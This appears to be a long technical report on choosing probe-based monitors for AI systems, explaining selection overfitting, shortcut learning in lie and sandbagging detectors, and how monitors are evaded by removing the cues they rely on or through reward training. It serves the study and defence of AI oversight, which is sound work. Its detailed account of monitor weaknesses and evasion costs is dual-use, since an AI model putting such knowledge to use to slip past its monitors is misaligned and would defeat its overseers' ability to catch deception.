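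The method needs no new training if the developer has stored every candidate's scores. Bailey and colleagues recommend 16 blocks, which gives 12,870 splits (their paper prints 12,780). To calculate accuracy for each half, the developer can add up the correct answers in its blocks, but must recalculate AUROC from the individual scores. Each half has only half the data, so the ranking is noisier than in the real search.

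Bailey and colleagues suggest rejecting strategies when the probability of overfitting is above 5%, but they acknowledge that it can be high when all the strategies are good. That limit would therefore be a poor guide for a sweep over probes. If 20 near-copies all work well, the winner on one half of the data may rank 15th on the other with almost no drop in score. The average drop in score from one half to the other is more useful in that case.

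Adding bad candidates can also make the result misleadingly good. If the developer adds four monitors that get only 30 answers right in every block, A to D always take the first four places out of eight. The probability of overfitting falls from 85% to 0%, although the search still chooses the same monitors. Leaving out candidates that the search tried can distort it too. For a search that uses earlier scores to create new candidates, Bailey and colleagues say to include only the final result of each complete search. A developer who has run such a search only once has just one result, so there is nothing to rank. Bailey and colleagues also warn against choosing a strategy by its probability of overfitting, since the search would then overfit that number.

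### A correction from order statistics

McLatchie and Vehtari (2023), in *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics*, estimate how large a lead luck alone would produce from the scores the search has already recorded. An order statistic is a value defined by its rank, such as the largest of K draws. Their method starts from each candidate's lead over a baseline classifier and works as follows:

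1. Find the median lead, and estimate the spread σ̂ from the candidates above it by fitting the upper half of a normal curve.
2. Calculate S = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(2K)), where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. This approximates the largest of K independent normal draws.
3. If the best lead is smaller than S·σ̂, treat the candidates as equally good.

For 100 candidates, S is 2.58, slightly above the exact average of 2.51. If the spread is 0.008, the limit is 0.021, so luck could explain a winner's lead of 0.015 over the baseline.

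McLatchie and Vehtari also use this limit to decide when to stop a forward search, which adds one feature at a time and keeps whichever raises the score most. They subtract 1.5·S·σ̂ from any gain smaller than the limit, S·σ̂, and leave larger gains alone. They add up the corrected gains and stop where the total is highest. Suppose the first three features raise a monitor's score by 0.040, 0.015 and 0.006, and the limit is 0.010 each time. The third gain becomes 0.006 − 0.015 = −0.009, which lowers the total, so the developer keeps the first two features.

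The factor 1.5 is a rough choice based on a correlation that earlier work measured in one example. It affects the estimate of final performance but hardly affects where the search stops, because subtracting 1.0 or 2.0 times the limit would also turn every gain below the limit negative. On four real datasets, the rule selected slightly fewer features than a more elaborate method that McLatchie and Vehtari recommend where it is available, with similar predictive performance. The correction takes seconds or minutes, while the forward search can take hours.

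The formula assumes that the candidates' leads are independent draws from the same normal distribution. McLatchie and Vehtari warn that similar candidates break this assumption and can make the method underestimate the bias. They saw slight underestimates when there were only as many data points as features, and an overcorrection on one real dataset. In a sweep over probes, the method could overcorrect because near-copies make K larger than the number of distinct candidates, and because real differences in quality widen the spread that the method treats as noise.

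With at least ten candidates, the developer can check whether the highest leads are too extreme for a normal curve. If they are, McLatchie and Vehtari advise using nested cross-validation or resampling instead. They developed the method for the log score, which rewards a classifier for giving the correct label a high probability. The method's accuracy for AUROC is uncertain, especially for scores near 1, which have little room to rise.

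### Comparing whole searches

A developer may want to know which search procedure tends to find better monitors, for example 100 seeds of one architecture or 100 seeds of another. Comparing the two winners uses only one result from each procedure, while a best-of-k bootstrap uses the other seeds as well. The developer draws k recorded seeds at random with replacement, keeps the one with the best validation score and notes its test score. Repeating this many times for both procedures shows how often each produces the better monitor.

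Kramár and colleagues used this method with k = 100. Their best architectures beat linear probes in every resample. But their chosen architecture beat a variant that combined tokens differently in only 48% of resamples, so the data gave no reason to prefer either.

The bootstrap can rely on surprisingly few seeds. With n recorded seeds, the chance that the seed ranked i on validation data wins a draw of k is

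((n − i + 1)/n)^k − ((n − i)/n)^k

When n and k are both 100, the top seed is selected in 63% of the draws, the second in 23% and the third in 9%. The test scores of these three seeds therefore make up about 95% of the results, and one lucky score among them can decide the comparison. With k = 10, the top 26 seeds would make up the same share, but the result would then apply to a search over ten seeds. To compare searches over 100 seeds more reliably, the developer needs to train several hundred.

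*Show Your Work* (2019) uses an exact formula for a related quantity, the expected best validation score after a given number of trials. The formula removes the error from random resampling, but not the error from recording too few trials.

### Making luck matter less

Averaging scores across training seeds reduces the noise that a search can select for. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) train their attention probes from three seeds and average the scores instead of picking the best seed. If the seeds' random variations are independent, averaging three cuts their variance to a third. Averaging doesn't reduce the noise from having few validation examples, because all three seeds share those examples.

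When the leading candidates are too close to separate, McLatchie and Vehtari recommend combining them in an ensemble, by averaging their predictions or learning a weight for each, instead of choosing one. For linear probes on the same layer, this adds little computation. An ensemble whose members are fixed in advance and weighted equally involves no selection, but if the developer chooses the members or weights by validation score, the ensemble is another candidate in the search and can overfit too.

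The developer can also use the one-standard-error rule and choose the simplest candidate whose score is within one standard error of the best. If a neural network has the best AUROC, 0.90, with a standard error of 0.02, the developer would choose a linear probe with 0.885 over it. The developer needs to decide in advance what counts as simpler, such as fewer features or a heavier penalty on large weights.

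The rule can lose real performance when candidates are scored on the same validation examples. If each score has standard error s and the errors have correlation ρ, the standard error of the difference is s·√(2(1−ρ)). At ρ = 0.9 this is 0.45s, so a candidate that trails the best by s is behind by more than two standard errors of the difference. McLatchie and Vehtari tested a rule that favors simplicity more strongly, choosing the smallest classifier within two standard errors of the best. It selected the fewest features on all four real datasets but predicted less well than their correction.

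All of these checks are easier if the developer logs every candidate, including abandoned prompts and failed architectures. The log should contain each candidate's score on every validation example, when the developer tried it, and which earlier results led to it. Someone else can then repeat the split-half test, estimate the correlation between candidates, and see whether the search was adaptive. They can't do any of this with only the best score and the settings that produced it.

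### A shortcut passes every check

An untouched test set usually comes from the same collection as the validation data, and the other methods reuse the validation data. All these methods can therefore detect a monitor that won because of a lucky sample, but not one that depends on a quirk of the whole collection. *Model validation in machine learning* warns that nested validation cannot fix unrepresentative data or wrong labels. Alve similarly notes that shuffling labels cannot rule out features that merely stand in for the label.

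The monitor in the earlier example, which responds to long file names in sabotage transcripts, will score well on every fold and on the test set. Shuffling the labels breaks the link between file names and sabotage, so the real score will look far too high to be chance. The monitor will also rank near the top on both halves of every split, and its lead will exceed the order-statistics limit. A split between scenarios might reveal the problem, but only if some scenarios lacked long file names.

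Bajwa and Poesio's deception probes had near-perfect scores within the collection they were trained on, which consisted of true statements that followed an instruction to be honest or deceptive. Bajwa and Poesio chose a layer by cross-validation on the training data, where it had an AUROC of 1.000, and three of their five probes also scored 1.000 on held-out statements. The best probe reached 0.992 on AI Liar, where the answers are also identical and only the instructions differ. The best AUROC was 0.706 on role-playing scenarios in which the answers differ. The probes may have learned a shortcut, or deception in the role-playing scenarios may be harder for an 8-billion-parameter model to represent. Testing on more splits of the original statements could not distinguish these explanations.

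## When the search picks a shortcut instead of the real signal

A classifier that relies on a shortcut keeps working on new examples from the same source and fails only when the data come from somewhere else, whereas one that has fitted noise does badly even on new examples from the same source. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a small network that learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than chance when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned location. Counting white pixels would also have worked, since the moons were smaller. Tests on pictures with the same layout could not have shown whether the network was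 using one of these rules or recognising the shape.

Geirhos and colleagues also describe a pneumonia classifier that worked well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on X-rays from other hospitals. It had learned to recognise each hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and to use that hospital's pneumonia rate in its predictions.

### A shortcut that beats the real signal

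Suppose one monitor uses the real signal and is right 85% of the time, both in validation and in use. Another uses a shortcut that is right 95% of the time on the validation data but 50% of the time in use. On 500 validation examples, the standard errors of their scores are 1.6 and 1.0 points. If their errors are independent, the difference between the scores has a standard error of 1.9 points, so the shortcut's expected lead of 10 points is more than five standard errors. The monitor that uses the real signal would score higher less than once in ten million searches, so the developer would almost always deploy the one that uses the shortcut.

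With only 50 validation examples, the search would still pick the better monitor about 3% of the time. More validation data therefore makes the search more likely to pick the wrong one. Trying more candidates doesn't help either. Among 2,500 monitors that use the real signal and make independent errors, the highest score by chance would be about 91%, still below 95%.

A monitor that combines both features has the same problem. If the features' errors are independent and the two classes are equally common, the most accurate combination weights each feature by the logarithm of its odds of being right. The weights are ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 for the shortcut and ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73 for the real signal. The shortcut outweighs the real signal whenever they disagree, so the combined monitor always gives the same answer as the shortcut alone.

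Changing the mix of validation data does help. If a share f of the examples comes from conditions where the shortcut is no better than guessing, its accuracy falls to 95 − 45f percent, which is below 85% once f exceeds about 22%. If the new examples reverse the shortcut, so that it is right only 5% of the time on them, a share of just over 11% is enough.

### Monitors that tie in validation and differ in use

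In this example, the search picks the shortcut because it is the better predictor on the validation data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this a structural failure and contrasts it with underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified when it could return many classifiers that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. Which one the developer gets then depends on arbitrary choices such as the random seed.

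If the shortcut is right 85% of the time in validation instead of 95%, the example becomes underspecified, meaning that validation accuracy can't distinguish the shortcut from the real signal. Suppose 19 monitors use such shortcuts, one uses the real signal, and all 20 make independent errors. The search then picks the monitor that uses the real signal 1 time in 20, and more validation data from the same source doesn't improve those odds.

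D'Amour and colleagues give a simple example from epidemiology. Early in an epidemic, the number of infections grows at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and D is how long they stay infectious. We can estimate this difference from early data, but not β and D separately. Infections grow at 0.3 per day both when β = 0.5 and D = 5 days and when β = 0.4 and D = 10 days. But in the standard model, 23% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair of values and 40% with the second.

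D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing with real data when they built 1,000 linear predictors of eye pressure from people's genes. Some genetic variants nearly always occur together, so each predictor used a different representative of each cluster. All 1,000 did about equally well on British people. Their performance varied much more on other people, and the rank correlation between their scores on British people and their scores on others was only 0.135. A search over probes makes similar choices between neighbouring layers.

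They also trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points on ordinary test images and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones. The correlation between the two accuracies was too weak to distinguish from zero, so choosing the seed with the best ordinary score would have been little better than choosing at random for accuracy on pixelated images.

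When a probe is trained to detect whether a model is telling the truth, a shortcut can fit the training data exactly as well as the real signal. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) set up a game in which the prompt gives a language model a secret bit. The model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. With allies, the true answer and the answer the game prescribes are always the same, so a probe trained only on ally conversations could be tracking either. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. With rivals, the two answers are always opposites, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.1 for the truth must have an AUROC of 0.9 for the prescribed answer.

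In one version of the game, two probes had 100% accuracy on held-out ally conversations. On the same rival conversations, their AUROCs for the truth were 0.080 and 0.986. The probes read the same layer of the same model and differed only in the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) used to collect their training data. A developer who validated only on ally conversations would have had no reason to prefer the second probe.

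### A stress test for lie detectors

Lie detectors are prone to shortcuts because researchers usually produce lies by instructing a model to lie, and the instruction then predicts the label. More generally, probe training data are almost always synthetic (*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, 2026), so any pattern in the generator's output can become a shortcut. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested classifiers meant to catch sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. The classifiers had learned to identify which model wrote a text instead of whether it was deceptive, so they caught 89% of cases when the data mixed texts from several models but only 2% when all the texts came from the same model.

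In the most detailed test, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (September 2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues asked three language models 1,486 factual questions. Each model answered every question once as a helpful assistant and once as a persona that denies the relevant fact, which gave 8,916 responses. The 15 personas included a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. The researchers counted a reply as a lie if it contradicted what the model consistently says as an assistant, even if it fitted the persona.

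In the first test, each reply followed the system prompt that had produced it, so a probe could get a perfect score just by recognising persona prompts. In the second, the shared-persona test, the researchers placed both the true and the false reply after the persona's prompt, so a probe could no longer use the prompt to tell them apart.

They then made three smaller datasets to find out what the probes were tracking. In each, a feature that usually accompanies truth accompanies falsehood instead:

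- **Likelihood** (200 replies). The conversation contains a series of questions in which false answers earn points, so another false answer is the more likely continuation.
- **Persona belief** (200 replies). The system prompt describes a character who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13, but leaves open whether the answer should agree with her.
- **Instruction compliance** (400 replies). The system prompt demands an answer in square brackets. Asked for 7 + 6, the true reply is "(13)" and the false one is "[11]".

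A probe that tracks truth should have an AUROC near 1 on all three, and one that tracks the other feature should have an AUROC near 0. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B and identifies each probe by its training data.

| Training data | Own prompts | Shared persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
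| The same statements as chat replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Role-play with a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
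| "Yes" or "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Yes" or "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| The researchers' new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On the compliance test, eight of the nine earlier probes had an AUROC below 0.5. With 200 true and 200 false replies, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 is about 0.03, so even 0.393 is well below chance. The ninth probe scored 0.956, but it was below chance on the personas' own prompts and ranked every pair backwards on the persona-belief test, so its high score on the compliance test probably comes from pointing in the wrong direction.

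Six of the nine probes had scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on the first test. A developer choosing among them by that test would have picked the role-play probe, whose AUROC fell from 0.941 to 0.819 on the shared-persona test. The best choice would have been the probe that came third on the first test, whose AUROC barely changed, from 0.906 to 0.901. It was trained on true and false replies that followed the same system prompt, so the prompt couldn't predict the label.

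Unnatural text alone can't explain the drop on the shared-persona test, even if one of the two replies is text the model would not have written after that prompt. The researchers checked this by placing both replies after the ordinary assistant prompt, where the false reply is the unnatural one. Seven of the nine earlier probes did better there than on the shared-persona test, and the "Did you lie?" probe rose from 0.328 to 0.991.

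The three features don't fully explain them either. The shared-persona test reverses likelihood and compliance, so a probe that tracks compliance should fail it. But the probe with the lowest compliance score, 0.032, had the highest shared-persona score of the earlier nine. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three small datasets and 0.171 on the shared-persona test. Von Klinski and colleagues take this as a sign that other misleading features remain to be found. The compliance test may also cover only one simple kind of instruction, if most of it resembles the sums with brackets that they print as examples.

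### Early layers and system prompts

A system prompt that reveals the label can also distort the choice of layer. For each probe, von Klinski and colleagues planned to use the earliest layer with the highest validation AUROC, measured on held-out data from that probe's own training set. For most probes, this was near the middle of Llama 3.3 70B's 80 layers, but it was layer 4 for the probe trained on honest or dishonest instructions and layer 5 for the one trained on "Are you being deceptive?" If an instruction or a single word separates the classes perfectly, many layers will tie for the highest AUROC, and the rule will pick the earliest.

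The researchers replaced both choices with layers 22 and 36, which did best on a separate role-play dataset. At layer 4, the instruction probe had scored close to chance on most tests. The change raised its AUROC on the personas' own prompts from 0.645 to 0.862, but lowered its shared-persona score from 0.472 to 0.438 and its compliance score from 0.520 to 0.170. The new layer helped most where the system prompt revealed the answer, so choosing layers on a second dataset had not removed the shortcut.

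In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (May 2026), Kumar excluded the first 30% of layers from the search to keep it from picking a shortcut. The probes had to distinguish answers given under an instruction to be honest from answers given under an instruction to lie. In all four Gemma 3 models, AUROC passed 0.98 within the first 15% to 20% of layers, and Kumar suspected that these layers encoded the system prompt rather than deception.

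AUROC stayed above 0.996 in all the layers that were not excluded, so validation scores gave little basis for choosing among them. When Kumar resampled the data for the 4-billion-parameter model with no layers excluded, the 95% interval for the best layer ran from layer 1 to layer 32 of 34.

Excluding early layers doesn't stop a probe from detecting the instruction, since later layers can carry it too. In 29% to 41% of Kumar's "deceptive" examples, the model's answer contained the correct answer despite the instruction to lie. A probe that detected false answers should have done worse on these. But for the 4-billion-parameter model, the AUROC was 0.999 on the failed lies and 0.998 on the successful ones. For the 27-billion-parameter model, it was 0.998 on the failed lies and 1.000 on the successful ones. Kumar concludes that the probes detect the deceptive prompt, whether or not a lie follows.

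The choice among the remaining layers may still matter a great deal in use. Kumar tested the 27-billion-parameter model's probe on answers in eight unusual styles, such as pirate talk and sarcasm, and got a mean AUROC of 0.485 at layer 27. In a second experiment, a probe trained without any of these styles averaged about 0.92 at layer 34. Kumar attributes the difference to the layer. But the 4-billion-parameter model's average also rose between the experiments, from 0.76 to 0.91, and Kumar mentions no change of layer for that model, so something else may have contributed.

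### Training data that break the correlation

If a feature accompanies truth in the training data, a developer can add examples in which it doesn't. Von Klinski and colleagues trained the new probe in the table on the same simple statements as two of the earlier ones, but added yes-or-no questions whose system prompt orders the wrong answer. For example, the system prompt tells the model always to answer "No", and the question is whether oxygen has the symbol O. The true answer, "Yes", is then disobedient and very unlikely. These examples make up a third of the training data. In the earlier numerical example, reversing the shortcut on a third of the data would cut its accuracy from 95% to 65%, far below that of the real signal.

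The new probe scored 0.976 on the shared-persona test with Llama, 0.988 with Gemma 4, and 0.900 with Gemma 3, where one earlier probe scored higher, at 0.934. The researchers also changed one part of the method at a time. Reading the activations at the end of the reply instead of at the last word of the statement raised the oldest probe's shared-persona score from 0.607 to 0.898. Putting the statements in chat format made little difference. Adding the reversed questions, which covered only topics already in the training statements, then raised the shared-persona score from 0.885 to 0.975 and the compliance score from 0.105 to 1.000.

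The perfect scores on the three small datasets are weak evidence because the researchers built the probe to resist the three features these datasets test, and they acknowledge that the result is not very surprising. The 0.976 is more informative because the training data contained no personas, but the shared-persona test reverses two of those three features. The earlier probes' failures on persona data had also prompted the search for misleading features, so this wasn't an untouched test set. Some results were well below the average, such as the AUROC of 0.693 for a wizard from the Harry Potter books with Gemma 3.

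Jayabahu separated truth from the prescribed answer in a similar way, by training a probe on both ally and rival conversations. For a version of Gemma 2 9B that had learned through rewards to deceive rivals, the AUROC for truth on rival conversations rose from 0.006 to 1.000. The activations already contained the information, but the second probe also had about twice as many training examples, including labelled rival conversations, so Jayabahu doesn't attribute the whole gain to this separation.

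Both remedies depend on knowing which features to separate. Someone who thought of compliance but not model identity would have balanced compliance and left the model-identity shortcut in place.

### A shortcut that also holds in use

Some shortcuts keep working after deployment. In the numerical example, suppose the shortcut holds in a share h of real traffic and is no better than guessing in the rest. Its accuracy is then 50 + 45h percent, which exceeds the real signal's 85% when h is above 78%. If accuracy were all that mattered, the developer would then be right to use the shortcut.

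Researchers don't agree on what makes a correlation spurious. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, reviewed 65 papers and found that very few used the statistical definition, under which a correlation is spurious if it isn't causal. Researchers more often objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, failed on new data, wasn't something a person would use, or caused social or ethical harm. A correlation can be spurious by one of these standards but not by another. Bell and Wang give the example of the height of the tides and the brightness of the night, which reliably predict each other because both depend on the phase of the moon, although neither causes the other.

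Whether a feature counts as a shortcut depends on the threat. Kumar's probes detect an instruction to lie, and Kumar suggests using them as "intent monitors" on that basis. For a developer worried about businesses that tell a model to deceive their customers, the instruction is a large part of what the monitor should catch. But when a model deceives without being told to, there is no instruction to detect. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) describes a lie detector with an overall AUROC of 0.94 to 0.98 that separated instructed lies from the truth almost perfectly but barely distinguished spontaneous lies from it.

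Deploying a monitor can also break the correlation it relies on. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that used the ink doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The ink did predict cancer, but a classifier meant to help doctors decide which spots are suspicious has to work before anyone has marked them. Similarly, a monitor could learn to recognise the warnings that an older filter adds to bad replies, then stop working when it replaces that filter.

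*Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark for image classifiers, acknowledges that people also use context, and treats a shortcut as harmful when it can trigger a prediction by itself. For a monitor, it is usually worse if the shortcut's absence is enough to prevent an alarm, because the monitor then misses every unwanted output without the shortcut and is easier to evade.

Overall accuracy doesn't show this problem because it doesn't distinguish between kinds of errors. Suppose a monitor that relies on the instruction to lie catches 950 of 1,000 deceptive replies but misses all 50 spontaneous lies. A monitor that uses the real signal catches only 850, but its misses are spread evenly, so it misses about 7 or 8 of the spontaneous lies. The first monitor is better if all lies are equally harmful, but the second is better if a spontaneous lie is more than about 3.4 times as harmful as an instructed one.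 Relying on a stable shortcut can therefore be reasonable, but it is wrong to report the 95% as a rate for detecting deception in general.

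## Why a monitor chosen this way can be easy to evade

An unwanted output may happen to lack the shortcut that a monitor relies on. Someone can also remove the shortcut to evade the monitor, and training that rewards a model for low monitor scores can have the same effect. How easily this happens depends on how many features the monitor uses and how hard they are to change, neither of which validation scores measure.

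### Evasion and degradation

Evasion occurs when unwanted outputs come to score below the monitor's fixed threshold. Degradation occurs when the monitor can no longer separate unwanted from acceptable outputs at any threshold. The ten outputs scored at the start of this report show the difference. At a threshold of 0.5, that monitor caught three of the four unwanted outputs, and its AUROC was 0.875.

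If every score halves, the order of the scores and the AUROC stay the same. But the highest unwanted output now scores 0.46, so the monitor flags nothing. The developer can fix this by halving the threshold. If instead the acceptable outputs all score 0.3 higher and the unwanted ones don't change, the monitor still catches three of the four unwanted outputs but now also flags four of the six acceptable ones. Its AUROC falls to 0.58, and changing the threshold can't fix that.

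An opponent who changes only harmful outputs often reduces both the share of them that the monitor catches and its AUROC. If only the harmful outputs' scores halve, the monitor catches none of those outputs and its AUROC falls to 0.625. Training can also change the scores of acceptable outputs, because it affects everything the model writes.

Training can produce evasion even when no one is trying to defeat the monitor. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), a model earned rewards for correct code but lost some of them when a probe gave its responses a high score. In one run, the probe penalised the model consistently for about 250 steps, and then the responses collapsed into useless text that earned no reward for correctness but also no penalty. The paper counts this as a form of evasion, although the text was not harmful. Heavier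 penalties made such collapses significantly more common. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* raises a related concern, warning that reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour "may be fragile under different training procedures".

### The cost of changing a feature

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, describe detection as a game between a classifier and an adversary. Each feature has a cost of change, and the adversary gains a fixed amount if a malicious example passes as innocent. For a classifier that adds up a contribution from each feature, the adversary's problem is to

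minimise the total cost of the changes, subject to: total fall in score ≥ score − threshold

The adversary makes the changes only if it would gain more than it would lose by making them. It can ignore features that the classifier doesn't use, since changing them doesn't affect the score.

One test used a collection of emails with 481 spam messages, of which a standard classifier missed 94. A simulated adversary then altered the spam to get past the classifier, keeping the total penalty for its changes as low as possible. The classifier now missed 481, 477 or 408 messages under three sets of rules, which differed in the changes they allowed and the penalties for them. A classifier designed to expect these changes missed 93, 94 and 164 under the same rules, with no more false alarms than the standard classifier. Both sides knew each other's penalties exactly, which is unrealistic. When the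 two sides took turns adapting to each other under one set of rules, the classifier's performance kept alternating between two levels.

In *Strategic Classification* (2015), Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues study a similar game in which everyone who is classified can respond, including people who deserve to be accepted. In their example, a school notices that children from homes with many books do well. If the school uses this for admissions, parents can buy books that no one reads. In their model, a person changes a feature only if being accepted is worth more to them than the money or effort the change takes. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) repeated one of their experiments and found that once people could respond, accuracy fell from 81% to about 54% (guessing would give 50%). Training that correctly anticipated the responses brought accuracy back to about 80%.

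The effort needed to change features also limits how good any classifier can be. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) proves, for a simple class of functions measuring that effort, that the best achievable result never gets worse when changes become harder. This suggests that a developer should prefer features that are hard to change, but a search does not select for them if its score ignores that difficulty.

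### Three cues or ten

The argument that a search can favour monitors that are easy to evade has four premises:

1. The search keeps the candidate with the best validation score, and that score doesn't include the cost of evasion.
2. A redundant feature adds little to the score, so the search can drop it without a visible loss.
3. If a cheap feature and an expensive one predict the label equally well, the score gives no reason to prefer the expensive one.
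4. With fewer or cheaper features, an opponent needs fewer or cheaper changes to move an output across the threshold.

Suppose ten independent cues each appear in 90% of harmful outputs and 10% of harmless ones. One monitor counts all ten and flags an output with at least five. Another counts only three and flags an output with at least two. If a harmful output has every cue, an opponent has to remove six to get past the first monitor and two to get past the second.

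| | 3 cues, flag at 2 | 7 cues, flag at 4 | 10 cues, flag at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected errors on 50 harmful and 50 harmless outputs | 2.8 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Removals needed if all cues are present | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Average removals needed for a flagged harmful output | 1.75 | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| Harmful outputs still caught if an opponent can remove two cues from each | 0% | 85% | 98.7% |

On 100 validation examples, the monitors with three and ten cues differ by about three errors, and a search can easily hide that difference. There are 120 ways to choose three cues from ten, and each resulting monitor has about a 6% chance of making no errors on the 100 examples, so on average seven have a perfect score. The search will usually find at least one that ties with the ten-cue monitor or beats it. A developer who then chooses the simpler of two tied monitors, which is normally a sensible defence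 against overfitting, deploys one that fails after two changes.

With 1,000 validation examples, a three-cue monitor would make about 28 errors, so it would almost certainly not get a perfect score. More validation data therefore makes the search keep some redundant cues. But going from seven cues to ten prevents only about one error in 500 examples, even though it raises the number of cues that must be removed to evade the monitor from four to six. A search would need thousands of examples to detect the benefit.

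The developer could also respond by lowering the threshold. If an opponent can remove at most two cues, the ten-cue monitor can flag outputs with at least three cues instead of five, and it will still catch everything it would have caught before the removals. But more harmless outputs will also meet the lower threshold, so the false positive rate rises from 0.16% to 7%. This doesn't work for the three-cue monitor, because it would have to flag even outputs with no cues.

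### Feature selection under attack

Li and Vorobeychik (2014), in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, tested whether ordinary feature selection removes too many features. They ranked features by how much their frequency differed between malicious and innocent examples, a rule similar to the one Tillman and Mossing use for autoencoder features. They then trained four kinds of classifier on different numbers of top-ranked features, from 5 up to 1,000 on the largest of three datasets. Without an adversary, cross-validation error stopped improving beyond a certain number of features. When a simulated adversary altered the malicious test examples, the best number tended to be higher, so a developer who relied on cross-validation would tend to use too few.

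The difference could be larger when the adversary could replace one feature with another that served the same purpose. A small set of features leaves more of these substitutes unmonitored. Li and Vorobeychik tried merging interchangeable features into one, which often worked well on one email collection but poorly on another. A more general method trained the classifier against simulated adversaries, with a penalty that pushes weights to zero. This classifier kept more features when the adversary could query it more times, so the extra features were useful despite the penalty.

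A monitor that uses many features can still be easy to evade if some of them are easy to change. Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, measured the least effort needed to evade four classifiers of phishing websites. They counted a change that takes up to a day as one unit of effort and a change that takes weeks as four. With all 30 features, the classifiers had AUROCs between 0.979 and 0.995, but the median effort needed to evade each classifier was only 2 units. Three easily changed features accounted for about 80% or more of the changes in the lowest-effort evasions.

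A smaller set of seven easily changed features lowered the median effort needed to evade detection to 1 unit, and 62% of the detected sites could evade with one unit, compared with 31% for the full set. A set of eight features that were mostly hard to change left the median at 2, because it still contained one that was easy to change. But under a stricter rule that made some changes impossible, 17% to 19% of sites couldn't evade detection within the effort limit for each of at least two classifiers using this set. Fewer features can therefore be better if the search removes the ones that are easy to change.

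Allagan and colleagues conclude that the effort needed to evade a classifier depends on the features and not on the type of classifier. Their proof supports a weaker claim. It assumes that, for every classifier compared, some share of sites can evade with one easy change, and concludes that at least that share can evade with that much effort. A classifier that gave the easily changed features no weight would not meet the assumption. Their measurements are better evidence, although they cover one dataset and use effort values that the researchers chose.

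These studies involve spam and websites, so they support the premises for monitors of AI systems only by analogy. They also didn't vary how many candidates a search tried. In the AlphaEvolve search, misses rose on jailbreaks that the search's score left out. That search is closer to the case discussed here, but Kramár and colleagues didn't measure how many changes an evasion needed.

The premise about redundant features also depends on the kind of monitor. It fits GateWatch, whose monitors use an average of 3.8 autoencoder features, better than a linear probe that gives some weight to each of 4,096 activations. The number of inputs to a probe doesn't measure how hard it is to evade, because an opponent changes words, and changing one word can alter thousands of activations. A developer has to measure how much of the text an opponent must change.

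### Putting the cost of evasion into the search

If the problem is that the score ignores evasion, the obvious remedy is to include it. Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, choose the set of features that maximises

G + λS

where G is performance on ordinary data, S is the average minimum amount of change needed for a malicious example to evade, and λ sets how much S counts. For features that are only present or absent, S is a number of changes. At each step, the search adds or removes one feature, retrains the classifier, simulates evasion to estimate S and keeps the best result.

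S is 1.75 for the three-cue monitor and 5.0 for the ten-cue monitor. Zhang and colleagues divide S by its largest value among the candidates, so with λ = 0.5 the monitors get bonuses of 0.175 and 0.5. The ten-cue monitor would win unless its accuracy was more than 32.5 points lower. A λ that looks moderate can therefore let S outweigh a large difference in accuracy. Zhang and colleagues handle this by first deciding how much ordinary performance they can give up. For their spam filter, they allowed the share of spam caught at a 1% false positive rate to fall by at most one point, and they chose λ = 0.5 after preliminary tests on the training data.

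They compared this method with ordinary feature selection on spam, using sets of 1 to 499 features. The two methods performed about equally well without an attack, but under attack the new method caught significantly more spam, and evading it took more changes at every size of feature set. Two sets of features can therefore have nearly the same validation score but differ in how hard they are to evade, as the first premise requires.

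The results for malicious PDF files were similar but less certain. The new method did better in most cases, but when the attacker knew the classifier exactly, few of the differences were statistically significant. In this experiment the attacker could add features to a file but not remove them. The search therefore mainly chose features that were more common in malicious files, since the attacker couldn't hide these. It could not have found this preference from accuracy alone.

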